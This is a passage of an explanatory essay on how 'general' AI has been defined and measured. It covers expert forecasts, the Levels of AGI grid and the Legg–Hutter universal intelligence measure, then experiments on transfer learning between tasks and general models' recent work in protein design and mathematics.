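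Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a more representative group in 2016 and published the answers in May 2017, too late for the task force but in time for the Lords. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They set a higher bar, asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged forecasts gave a 10 percent chance of this within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45. They asked other respondents the same question about every *occupation*, and the averaged forecast did not reach 50 percent until 122 years. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the two answers should have been close. The gap suggests that the researchers did not have firm views and that their answers depended heavily on the wording.

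| | Müller and Bostrom | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | 2012–2013 | 2016 |
| Replies | 170 of 549 | 352 of 1,634 |
| What the machine can do | Most human professions, as well as a typical person | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers |
| 10 percent chance | By 2022 | Within 9 years |
| 50 percent chance | By 2040 | Within 45 years |

"Decades away" was therefore a fair summary of the typical view, but it left out the early part of the range. In both surveys, respondents put the chance of such a machine within about ten years at roughly one in ten, which is high enough for a government to take some interest. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The forecasts also do not show how much progress researchers had already made, because a person can think that a goal is decades away and that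 the field is moving towards it quickly.

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, instead surveyed the effort going into building AGI. Using published information, his November 2017 survey identified 45 projects in 30 countries. The largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European programme to simulate the brain. A sceptic could take this as support for the Lords committee, because none of the 45 projects had produced a machine with anything like a person's range of abilities. The survey also undermines any suggestion that general AI had not advanced because serious organisations were not working on it.

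### How fair the claims were

Both bodies were right about what machines could do. In 2016 and early 2018, no single system could hold an intelligent conversation, plan a journey and then learn an unfamiliar card game from an explanation. Bostrom told the committee, and Hall agreed, that current systems had very limited ability to reason, use common sense or truly understand language, and that their strength was recognising patterns.

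The claims are weaker as statements about research. One could defend them by arguing that results are the only safe measure of progress, because many promising AI methods have achieved little. On this view, if every such method counted as progress, nobody could ever report a lack of it. The General Problem Solver, for example, had a general strategy but proved useful for few problems. The Lords committee recalled that in the 1960s Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, expected researchers to solve machine intelligence "within a generation".

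This is a good reason for caution about any single method, but by 2018 the same few deep learning techniques had already worked on pictures, speech, translation and games, with less and less adjustment for each. An accurate report would have said that no existing machine was close to general AI and that it was too early to tell whether the new methods would lead to it.

The American task force came fairly close to that position. It wrote "little" rather than "little to no", had less evidence available, and acknowledged that work on narrow AI might help. The Lords committee's claim is harder to defend. The committee made the stronger claim later, after AlphaZero and the Transformer, and supported it by citing one witness who had been talking about consciousness.

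The claim seems to have drawn little attention when the Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018. According to Hansard (2018), Lord Clement-Jones opened by placing his committee between "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" and blind optimism, then discussed data, skills and ethics. Neither he nor Lord Holmes, who spoke next, mentioned general AI. Lord Hollick told the House that AI could perform complex tasks that people had taken to be "the preserve of humans", but he was concerned with its effect on productivity and jobs. A month earlier, Google researchers had released BERT, a Transformer that other developers could adapt to many language tasks with a little extra training.

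Underestimating the field also carried different risks for the two bodies. If the task force had made this mistake, the government would merely have funded some research that companies were going to do anyway. The Lords committee had set general AI aside, so the same mistake would leave Parliament with less warning of machines that could handle many kinds of task without being much like a person.

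## Breadth and skill as separate measures

The American task force and the Lords committee both asked how many tasks a system could do and how it compared with people, but the two can vary independently. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but can do almost nothing else. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would attempt translations, summaries and factual questions, but it did them all badly. OpenAI's researchers found that it answered about 4 percent of one set of factual questions correctly, and that its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three random sentences from the article.

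Breadth is how many different kinds of task a system can do, and skill is how well it does each one. A calculator is very good at arithmetic but can do almost nothing else, while GPT-2 could do many kinds of task, but with little skill. Calling one "narrow" and the other "general" describes only their breadth.

### The Levels of AGI grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) puts breadth and skill on separate axes, called generality and performance. It rates performance against people and, above the lowest level, only against adults who have the skill in question. A system that writes English, for example, is compared with literate adults who are fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level of performance.

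| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator software | People doing small jobs through an online service, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program that moved virtual blocks on command | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
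| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; AlphaZero | None yet |

The placements date from September 2023, and language models have improved greatly since. At the time, ChatGPT and its rivals wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy. A general system's rating depends on the level it reaches on *most* tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated these models "Emerging AGI", though some writers were already calling them AGI outright.

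The grid makes distinctions that the 2016 plan could not. The task force had given Watson and AlphaGo as its two examples of narrow systems that people called "superhuman", but the grid places them two levels apart, with neither at Level 5. Level 0 is less satisfactory because, unlike the other levels, it reflects what kind of thing a system is rather than how well it works. A calculator outperforms every human at arithmetic, so on performance alone it belongs at Level 5, but Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because they do not count it as AI.

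A rating can also depend on who is using the system. Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2 was at the Expert level because it made better pictures than most people can draw, but not at the Virtuoso level because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They added that it might be only Competent in practice because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work, though skilled prompt writers were selling theirs online.

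Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks that count toward the general column or fix the share of them that a system must master. They expected that share to be very high but below 100 percent, because individual people have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. They also wanted testers to keep adding new tasks, since no list could cover everything a general system might do.

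Other researchers have adapted the two axes to particular kinds of software. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, has five levels of automation and three levels of scope. It measures performance by how far the agent can work without human help, not by how it compares with a skilled adult.

### Degrees of generality

The grid has six rows for performance but only two columns for breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an agent's effects requires knowing how narrow or general it is. They proposed five levels of generality, plus a level zero for something that can do no task in any domain.

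| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games | Waymo's driverless cars |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
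| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None |

This distinguishes narrow systems better than the grid does, which puts AlphaGo and a driverless car in the same column although the car has to plan a route, watch for pedestrians and obey traffic law. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cared about such differences because they affect risk. A specialised agent can do serious damage in its own field but is unlikely to disrupt several sectors at once, whereas people will put a general-purpose agent to uses that nobody anticipated.

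The scale is coarser at the other end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working with tools, could control a web browser and call other programs, which ChatGPT-3.5 could not do alone, but both are at G.3. The scale also partly measures skill, although it was supposed to measure breadth. An agent needs "mastery" of its related tasks to reach G.2, but only has to operate successfully in different domains to reach G.3. A chatbot that is mediocre at fifty kinds of task could therefore reach G.3 without meeting the G.2 standard of mastery. Determining whether an agent has reached G.4 requires counting the domains of human thought, for which there is no agreed list.

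### Five domains and three averages

Even with an agreed list of domains, evaluators would have to choose how to combine the results. Suppose they score three imaginary systems from 0 to 100 in each of five domains.

| System | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 95, 90, 85, 60, 20 | 70 | 20 | about 61 |

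The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. For C, that product is 872,100,000. All three methods rank A last. C is more general than B by either mean, but B is more general by the minimum, so the ranking of B and C depends on the choice of method.

With the arithmetic mean, a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. A system that scored 20 in every domain would tie with A, which is perfect in a single domain, so the arithmetic mean cannot measure breadth on its own. The geometric mean is more sensitive to low scores, and a zero in any domain makes it zero. If C's lowest score fell from 20 to 2, its arithmetic mean would fall from 70 to about 66, but its geometric mean would fall from 61 to 39, just below B's.

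The right method depends on the use. Someone who can choose a different tool for each task would take A for the first domain, C for the next three and B for the last. Another job might need all five abilities in turn, with one failure ruining the result. If each score is the percentage chance of getting that step right, and the steps are independent, B completes about one job in a hundred and C about nine, so C is still the better choice despite its weak spot. The geometric mean gives the same ranking because it also depends on the product of the scores.

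The minimum makes sense when every ability has to reach some safe level. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities, such as memory or social interaction, and requires each of these results to pass a threshold. With a threshold of 30, B would pass and C would fail. The Lords committee's definition of general AI works the same way, because a machine that lacked one human intellectual capacity would not qualify however good it was at the rest.

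Morris and colleagues' definition of generality produces yet another ranking, because it counts the tasks on which a system reaches a threshold. With a pass mark of 50, C passes in four domains, A in one and B in none, so B is the least general of the three. With a pass mark of 30, B passes in all five and overtakes C. Breadth and skill are separate ideas, but counting the tasks a system can do requires first deciding how well it must do them.

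The result also depends on how evaluators divide abilities into domains. If they split C's weakest domain into nine smaller ones, and C scored 20 in each, its arithmetic mean would fall to about 39. Evaluators can settle the list of domains by taking it from research on human cognition, as Burnell and colleagues do.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

A more radical answer is to leave nothing out. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and took the range to be every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Shane Legg had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier and later worked on the Levels of AGI grid. The formula is short:

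$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total can never exceed 1.
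- $E$ is the set of all such environments, and $\sum$ means that the formula adds up the results for every one of them.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If it guesses correctly, it keeps the coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to work out the goal from the rewards, much as an animal does in a laboratory.

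The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every additional bit of complexity, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, for example. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but a person who answered 58 on an intelligence test would be marked wrong.

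Under this weighting, skill at a single complex task adds almost nothing to an agent's score. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, perfect play adds less than $10^{-300}$. Legg and Hutter compared Deep Blue with a very basic learning program that records how much reward each action has brought after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks one at random. A child who knew the rules could beat this program at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue on universal intelligence because it earns a little reward in a huge number of simple environments.

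*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that Legg and Hutter's weighting favors the simplest problems so heavily that an agent could get most of its score from trivial puzzles. Legg and Hutter could answer that an agent with a very high score must still do well in many complex environments. That is true, but it does little to help compare agents with lower scores.

The scores also depend on the computer, or programming language, used for the descriptions. Switching to another can change every program's length by up to some fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for any reasonable choice, but a difference of 20 bits is enough to change a weight by a factor of about a million. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats their suggestion to use the universal computer with the fewest internal states. This choice would be somewhat arbitrary,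 but it would let everyone use the same computer.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, even with unlimited time. To establish $K$ for an environment, a researcher would have to rule out every program shorter than the best one found so far. Some of those programs would still be running, and no general procedure can determine whether a running program will eventually stop and produce the right description. Legg and Hutter accept this and present their formula as a definition, not a test. For a test, they propose running the agent in a large sample of environments and replacing $K$ with a measure that also accounts for a program's running time, which makes it computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) is an attempt at such a test.

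The measure remains an ideal in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter. The report places "Universal AI" at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence, beyond human-level AGI and superintelligence. In 2007, Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would score well on their measure. They noted that much of the human brain processes information from the human senses, which makes it "quite specialized", and thought that some learning algorithms might outscore it.

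### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, went further in a podcast in late 2025, saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His example was chess, which he said people play badly because they don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves.

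Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X in December that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he considered a system general if its design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought that human brains and large AI models came close to this. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

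LeCun put the argument more fully in a paper with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Some of the argument's premises are much stronger than others.

According to the paper, evolution shaped people for survival, and they do poorly at tasks outside that range. Its first example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, who is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers now beat him easily. This is correct, but it concerns skill rather than breadth. Carlsen can also read a contract, cook dinner and learn a card game from a friend's explanation, and losing to computers at chess does not reduce the range of things he can do. The paper's other example, echolocation, is better because most people cannot do it at all, although some blind people learn to detect obstacles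 by clicking their tongues.

The paper also argues that people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible problems. For example, there are about a million possible pictures made of 20 squares, each black or white, and the number of ways to sort those pictures into two groups has more than 300,000 digits. No brain could learn more than a tiny fraction of these sortings. But nearly all of them follow no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise the group for each picture. Failing to learn a million arbitrary labels seems a poor reason to deny that a mind is general.

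A related premise comes from the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s. It implies, roughly, that no learning method beats another on average across all possible problems, if every problem has equal weight. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to rule out any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. Legg and Hutter had already answered this objection in 2007. The theorem does not apply to their measure, because they give simple environments more weight than complex ones. The real world is full of regularities, and a method can be good at finding many kinds of regularity without being good at noise. The theorem still supports the more modest point, which Hassabis conceded, that every learner has to favour some kinds of problem over others.

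The paper's strongest argument is that, with limited resources, a system that devotes all its capacity to one task should do better at it than a system of the same size that divides its capacity among many. Training on several tasks at once can make a network worse at each, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which was designed for a single scientific problem, and conclude that the AI that folds proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Their argument also assumes equal resources, and companies may spend far more on a general model than on any specialist. Even if specialists always performed better, that would be a reason to build them but would not show that general systems are impossible. LeCun seems to want more breadth than the slogan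 suggests. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he described today's successful protein models as "really specialized" and mentioned the hope of more generic ones.

Hassabis's case also has a weak premise, that theoretical capacity is enough to make a system general. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so what they could learn with unlimited amounts of each is irrelevant. Being able to run any program is also different from being able to learn. A home computer from 1985 could carry out any computation given enough memory, but it would learn nothing until a person wrote a learning program for it. If theoretical capacity were enough, almost every computer would be general, and the word would be of little use for telling systems apart.

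His remark about hunter-gatherers is more persuasive. Our ancestors did not survive by doing calculus or designing aircraft, yet people learn to do both. A defender of LeCun could say that these skills reuse old abilities such as planning and spatial reasoning, and that the Boeing 747, his example, took thousands of specialists, none of whom could have built it alone. Still, each of them could have trained for a different speciality. Calling people general in this sense compares them with other learners. Fast Company (2025) summarised the reply of LeCun's critics as saying that people are generalists next to "machine savants like calculators", even if they are not the best at everything.

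The two sides disagree more about terminology than about machines. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both men doubted that large language models alone would lead to human-level intelligence. In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task they can do and to learn useful tasks they cannot do. A machine that managed this would satisfy many existing definitions of AGI. The paper does not define "useful", so it still leaves open which tasks count.

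Its more helpful proposal is to measure how quickly a system learns new skills instead of counting the ones it already has. Systems B and C might look quite different if the evaluators gave each a sixth domain and a week to learn it. Their results would depend partly on whether anything they had learned in the first five domains helped in the sixth.

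## Whether learning transfers between tasks

Transfer, the use of what a system learned on one task to do or learn another, is central to the 2016 plan's definition of general AI. Most AI systems at the time could transfer very little, largely because of how engineers trained them. Engineers train language models differently, with a method that relies on transfer from the start.

### Labelled examples, pre-training and fine-tuning

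Suppose a shop wants a program that separates complaints from its other email. In the older method, engineers train a neural network, starting from random parameters, on thousands of emails that staff have labelled by hand. The network has to learn from these labelled emails alone that "broken" and "faulty" mean nearly the same thing and that "not happy" is the opposite of "happy". If the shop later wants to sort its email by product, the engineers collect new labels and start again from random parameters. Even in 2016 there were exceptions, such as medical image classifiers, which researchers often built from networks that had already learned to recognise ordinary photographs.

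The newer method has two stages. In the first, pre-training, a network learns to predict the next word in unlabelled text, which produces a language model. The network will predict the end of "I want a refund because the kettle arrived" better if it has picked up some grammar, the meanings of the words and a little about the faults kettles can have. In the second, fine-tuning, engineers continue training from the resulting parameters on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, such as a few hundred labelled emails. The network can already distinguish the emails in many ways, so it only has to learn which differences matter to the shop.

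One way to measure the benefit is to divide the number of labelled examples a network needs from scratch by the number it needs after pre-training, with the same target accuracy in both cases:

$$T = \frac{N_{\text{scratch}}}{N_{\text{pre-trained}}}$$

If the shop's network needs 20,000 labelled emails from scratch to reach 90 percent accuracy, but only 500 after pre-training, then T is 40. A value of 1 means the earlier training did not help. If the network needed 25,000 examples after pre-training, T would be 0.8, which is negative transfer. T also depends on the accuracy target. To reach 95 percent, the same network might need 60,000 emails from scratch and 6,000 after pre-training, and T would fall to 10. The ratio leaves out the cost of pre-training, which is enormous, though developers can spread it over every later use of the model.

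Ratios of this size had been measured before the Lords committee reported. In January 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder described fine-tuning a language model to classify short texts. With 100 labelled examples, the model distinguished favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones as well as a network trained from scratch on about ten times as many. For sorting news stories by topic, the ratio was about 20.

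A large language model can often perform a task without fine-tuning. In zero-shot use, the input contains only an instruction, such as a request to say whether an email is a complaint. In few-shot use, it also contains some worked examples, such as five correctly labelled emails, followed by the email to be sorted. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from its input (the context) while its parameters stay the same. The examples affect the answer only as part of the text from which the model predicts the next word. When zero-shot use works, the model needs no labelled examples, so T no longer has a finite value.

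### GPT-3 and Gato

In-context learning became widely known through GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) and tested it on dozens of tasks without fine-tuning it for any of them. For the few-shot tests, they usually put 10 to 100 examples in the input.

| Task | Correct with instructions only (%) | Correct with examples (%) |
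|---|---|---|
| Answering trivia questions | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| Supplying the last word of a story passage | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| Adding two three-digit numbers | 34.2 | 80.4 |
| Adding two five-digit numbers | 0.7 | 9.3 |

These results are poor by current standards, and GPT-3 failed completely at some tasks. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49.4 percent of the time, no better than chance. But GPT-3 used the same parameters for every task, and a user could change the task just by typing different text, so it did not fit the 2016 plan's description of narrow AI.

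It is less clear how much GPT-3 learned from the examples. In the story test, the missing text was always exactly one word, which the model could learn only from the examples, so part of the improvement came from learning what kind of answer was required. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the model might be recognising tasks it had seen in pre-training rather than learning new ones. To check whether it had memorised the arithmetic, they searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. They also gave the model invented words with definitions, such as "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down very fast, and it used them correctly in sentences. It cannot have seen those words before, though it had certainly seen many other definitions followed by examples.

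Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind tried to extend the approach beyond language in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). Their 1.2-billion-parameter system, Gato, captioned pictures, held conversations, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. The researchers converted words, image patches, button presses and the arm's joint movements into the same kind of sequence and trained a Transformer to predict the next item. Most of the data on games and robots came from specialised systems that could already do the tasks. Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.

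Gato's ability to do 604 tasks with a single set of parameters was impressive, but it is not evidence of transfer, because Gato was trained on all 604 and could in principle have kept its skills entirely separate. The researchers therefore held back four tasks, fine-tuned Gato on demonstrations of each, and compared it with an identical network that started from random parameters. The earlier training generally helped, but not with Atari boxing. Reed and colleagues suspected that the game's images looked too different from the rest of the data. They would have preferred to teach Gato new tasks by putting demonstrations in its input, as Brown and colleagues had done with GPT-3, but useful demonstrations were too long to fit.

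### Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

A more direct test of transfer is to train a model further in one subject and then test it in others. Mathematics is a popular choice because a computer can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had improved little elsewhere. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers then ran a controlled experiment. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had not been tuned for reasoning.

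They trained copies of this model on the same mathematics problems by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and the training program rewarded those with the right final answer, which made similar solutions more likely. Both methods made the model better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised its score on a programming test from 29.7 to 40.6 percent, while one version of supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9 percent. On a test of following instructions exactly, the model scored 69.2 percent before training, 70.0 percent after reinforcement learning, and 42.3 percent after the same version of supervised fine-tuning.

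Huan and colleagues summarised such results in a Transferability Index, which is the average relative gain on a group of other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, multiplied by 100. If a model's mathematics scores rose by 50 percent and its programming scores by 10 percent, its index for programming would be 20. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored about 80 for reasoning outside mathematics, which looks like very strong transfer.

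Most of that figure comes from one planning test, on which the model rose from 10.7 to 65.4 percent. Because the starting score was so low, this counts as a relative gain of more than 500 percent. Without the planning test, the published scores give an index of roughly 15. The starting score is also doubtful, because *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a score of 54.3 percent for the same untrained model on the planning benchmark. Some of the apparent transfer probably came from how Huan and colleagues tested the model. The improvement in programming is more convincing, since both groups found almost the same starting score there.

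Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48,000 of the same mathematics problems and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The results below are for reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

| Test (percent) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
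| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. On several tests, one model improved and the other got worse, although both were trained on the same problems. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not reverse its decline in tool use. Gemma also gained little in mathematics, so it had less to transfer. Its developers had already trained it to follow instructions, whereas Qwen had only been pre-trained. Some of Qwen's gains, such as the huge one on conversational questions, may therefore reflect learning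 to answer questions at all.

To explain the mixed results, Cheng and colleagues examined how Qwen solved problems. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions, before and after training, and had another model group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the untrained model used three methods, including binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the section left to search. After training, all 16 answers used binary search. Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model chooses the strategies it already has, so performance improves on tasks that need the favoured strategies and falls on tasks that need neglected ones. This fits the data fairly well, though about an eighth of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not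 appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts at that question.

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, the subject of the training might matter less than one would expect. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. Training on mathematics raised its score on short programming problems from 58.5 to 82.9 percent, although the prompts contained almost no programming. Training on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. On the 500 competition problems, the score rose from 71.6 percent to 79.2 with chat training and 79.8 with mathematics training. The chat responses were scored by a separate model that had learned human preferences, and nobody supplied correct answers.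 Yin and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from fewer mistakes in reasoning rather than from better formatting of answers.

Transfer from mathematics to chat was much weaker. On a test that compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model, the mathematics-trained model won 29.9 percent of the time and the chat-trained model 61.2 percent. Training that checks only the final number doesn't reward a model for being clear or helpful, so a model can get much better at mathematics while learning only some of what a good conversation requires.

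Other recent experiments complicate Huan and colleagues' contrast between the two training methods. *ROSS* (2026) tested a larger Qwen model. Training on mathematics improved its results on every programming and instruction-following test in the comparison, while training on code lowered one mathematics competition score by 1.77 points and raised two others by 1.61 and 2.70. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful mathematics solutions produced even larger gains in the other subjects, so imitation does not have to cause forgetting. The source of the imitated solutions may matter more. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on solutions from one Qwen model damaged Gemma more widely than it damaged another Qwen model.

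*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) used a method in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher model's predictions for each next word. It reports that students trained only on code or science questions generally improved at mathematics too. This is useful to developers, but it is weaker evidence that training on code improves mathematics, because the teacher could already do mathematics and could have passed on some of that ability through its predictions.

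Language models therefore do transfer learning between subjects, but only partly and in ways that are hard to predict. All of these experiments used models that were much smaller than the leading commercial ones and had already been pre-trained on text about nearly every subject. None of the experiments tested whether a system trained only on mathematics could use that training to learn something else.

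### Protein design and the Riemann hypothesis

General models have also begun to do work that developers used to leave to specialised systems. One example is the design of binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein and might block its action in a disease, for instance. A designer has to find a three-dimensional shape that fits the target, and then a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that will fold into that shape. Researchers normally use specialised AI models for each step. In 2025, OpenAI tried a compromise with GPT-4b micro, a version of a general model that it had trained further, mostly on protein sequences.

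*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, August 2026) describes a different approach, in which Anthropic's general models operated the specialised ones. Claude received a list of targets, a computing budget and about 16,000 words of guidance on running such a project. It researched each target, chose where a binder should attach, installed open-source design programs, and ranked its best 30 designs per target. People chose the targets and ordered the laboratory tests, but made none of the design decisions. Of 1,320 designs with reliable measurements, 354 (27 percent) bound to their targets. For one target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs worked, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition. Claude did the work of the project's scientist and programmer, while the specialised models produced the protein structures.

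In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that design proteins through reasoning and code. To design a binder for a receptor on immune cells, for example, GPT-6.2 first proposed ways in which the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran programs to explore suitable shapes. According to *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of binders for five targets, but specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs bound, or 10.9 percent, with at least one success for every target. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a success rate of 19 percent in its original paper, though a comparison between separate experiments is only rough.

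In a second round, which tested sequences, OpenAI's models rewrote the parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies) that attach to a target, and 128 of 182 new versions bound. This was easier because the models started from proteins that already worked. In a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7 percent of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. Goldfeder and colleagues had argued that a specialist should beat a generalist of equal size, and GPT-6.2's results are consistent with that. The internal model's score suggests that a much larger generalist may still beat a specialist, but OpenAI has yet to confirm the result in the laboratory.

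A more famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

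The models behind both achievements belong to families that OpenAI and Anthropic also sell for writing software, drafting letters and answering questions about tax, whereas AlphaGo could only play Go. The standard in the 2016 plan was how much re-engineering a system needs before it can do other work, and by that standard this is a very large change. Claude's 16,000 words of guidance were substantial preparation, but they were instructions in English and did not change the model itself.

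These results are weaker evidence about transfer. AI companies train their models heavily on mathematics and code, and pre-training text includes much biology. A model may excel at mathematics mostly because it was trained on mathematics, and outsiders cannot tell how much other subjects contributed without seeing the companies' training data. Some transfer seems likely, because a proof in Lean is also a computer program and GPT-6.2 used its programming skill to search for protein shapes. In both cases, however, the model combined things it had already learned. People can also keep what they learn on one project and use it on the next.

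### Keeping what is learned

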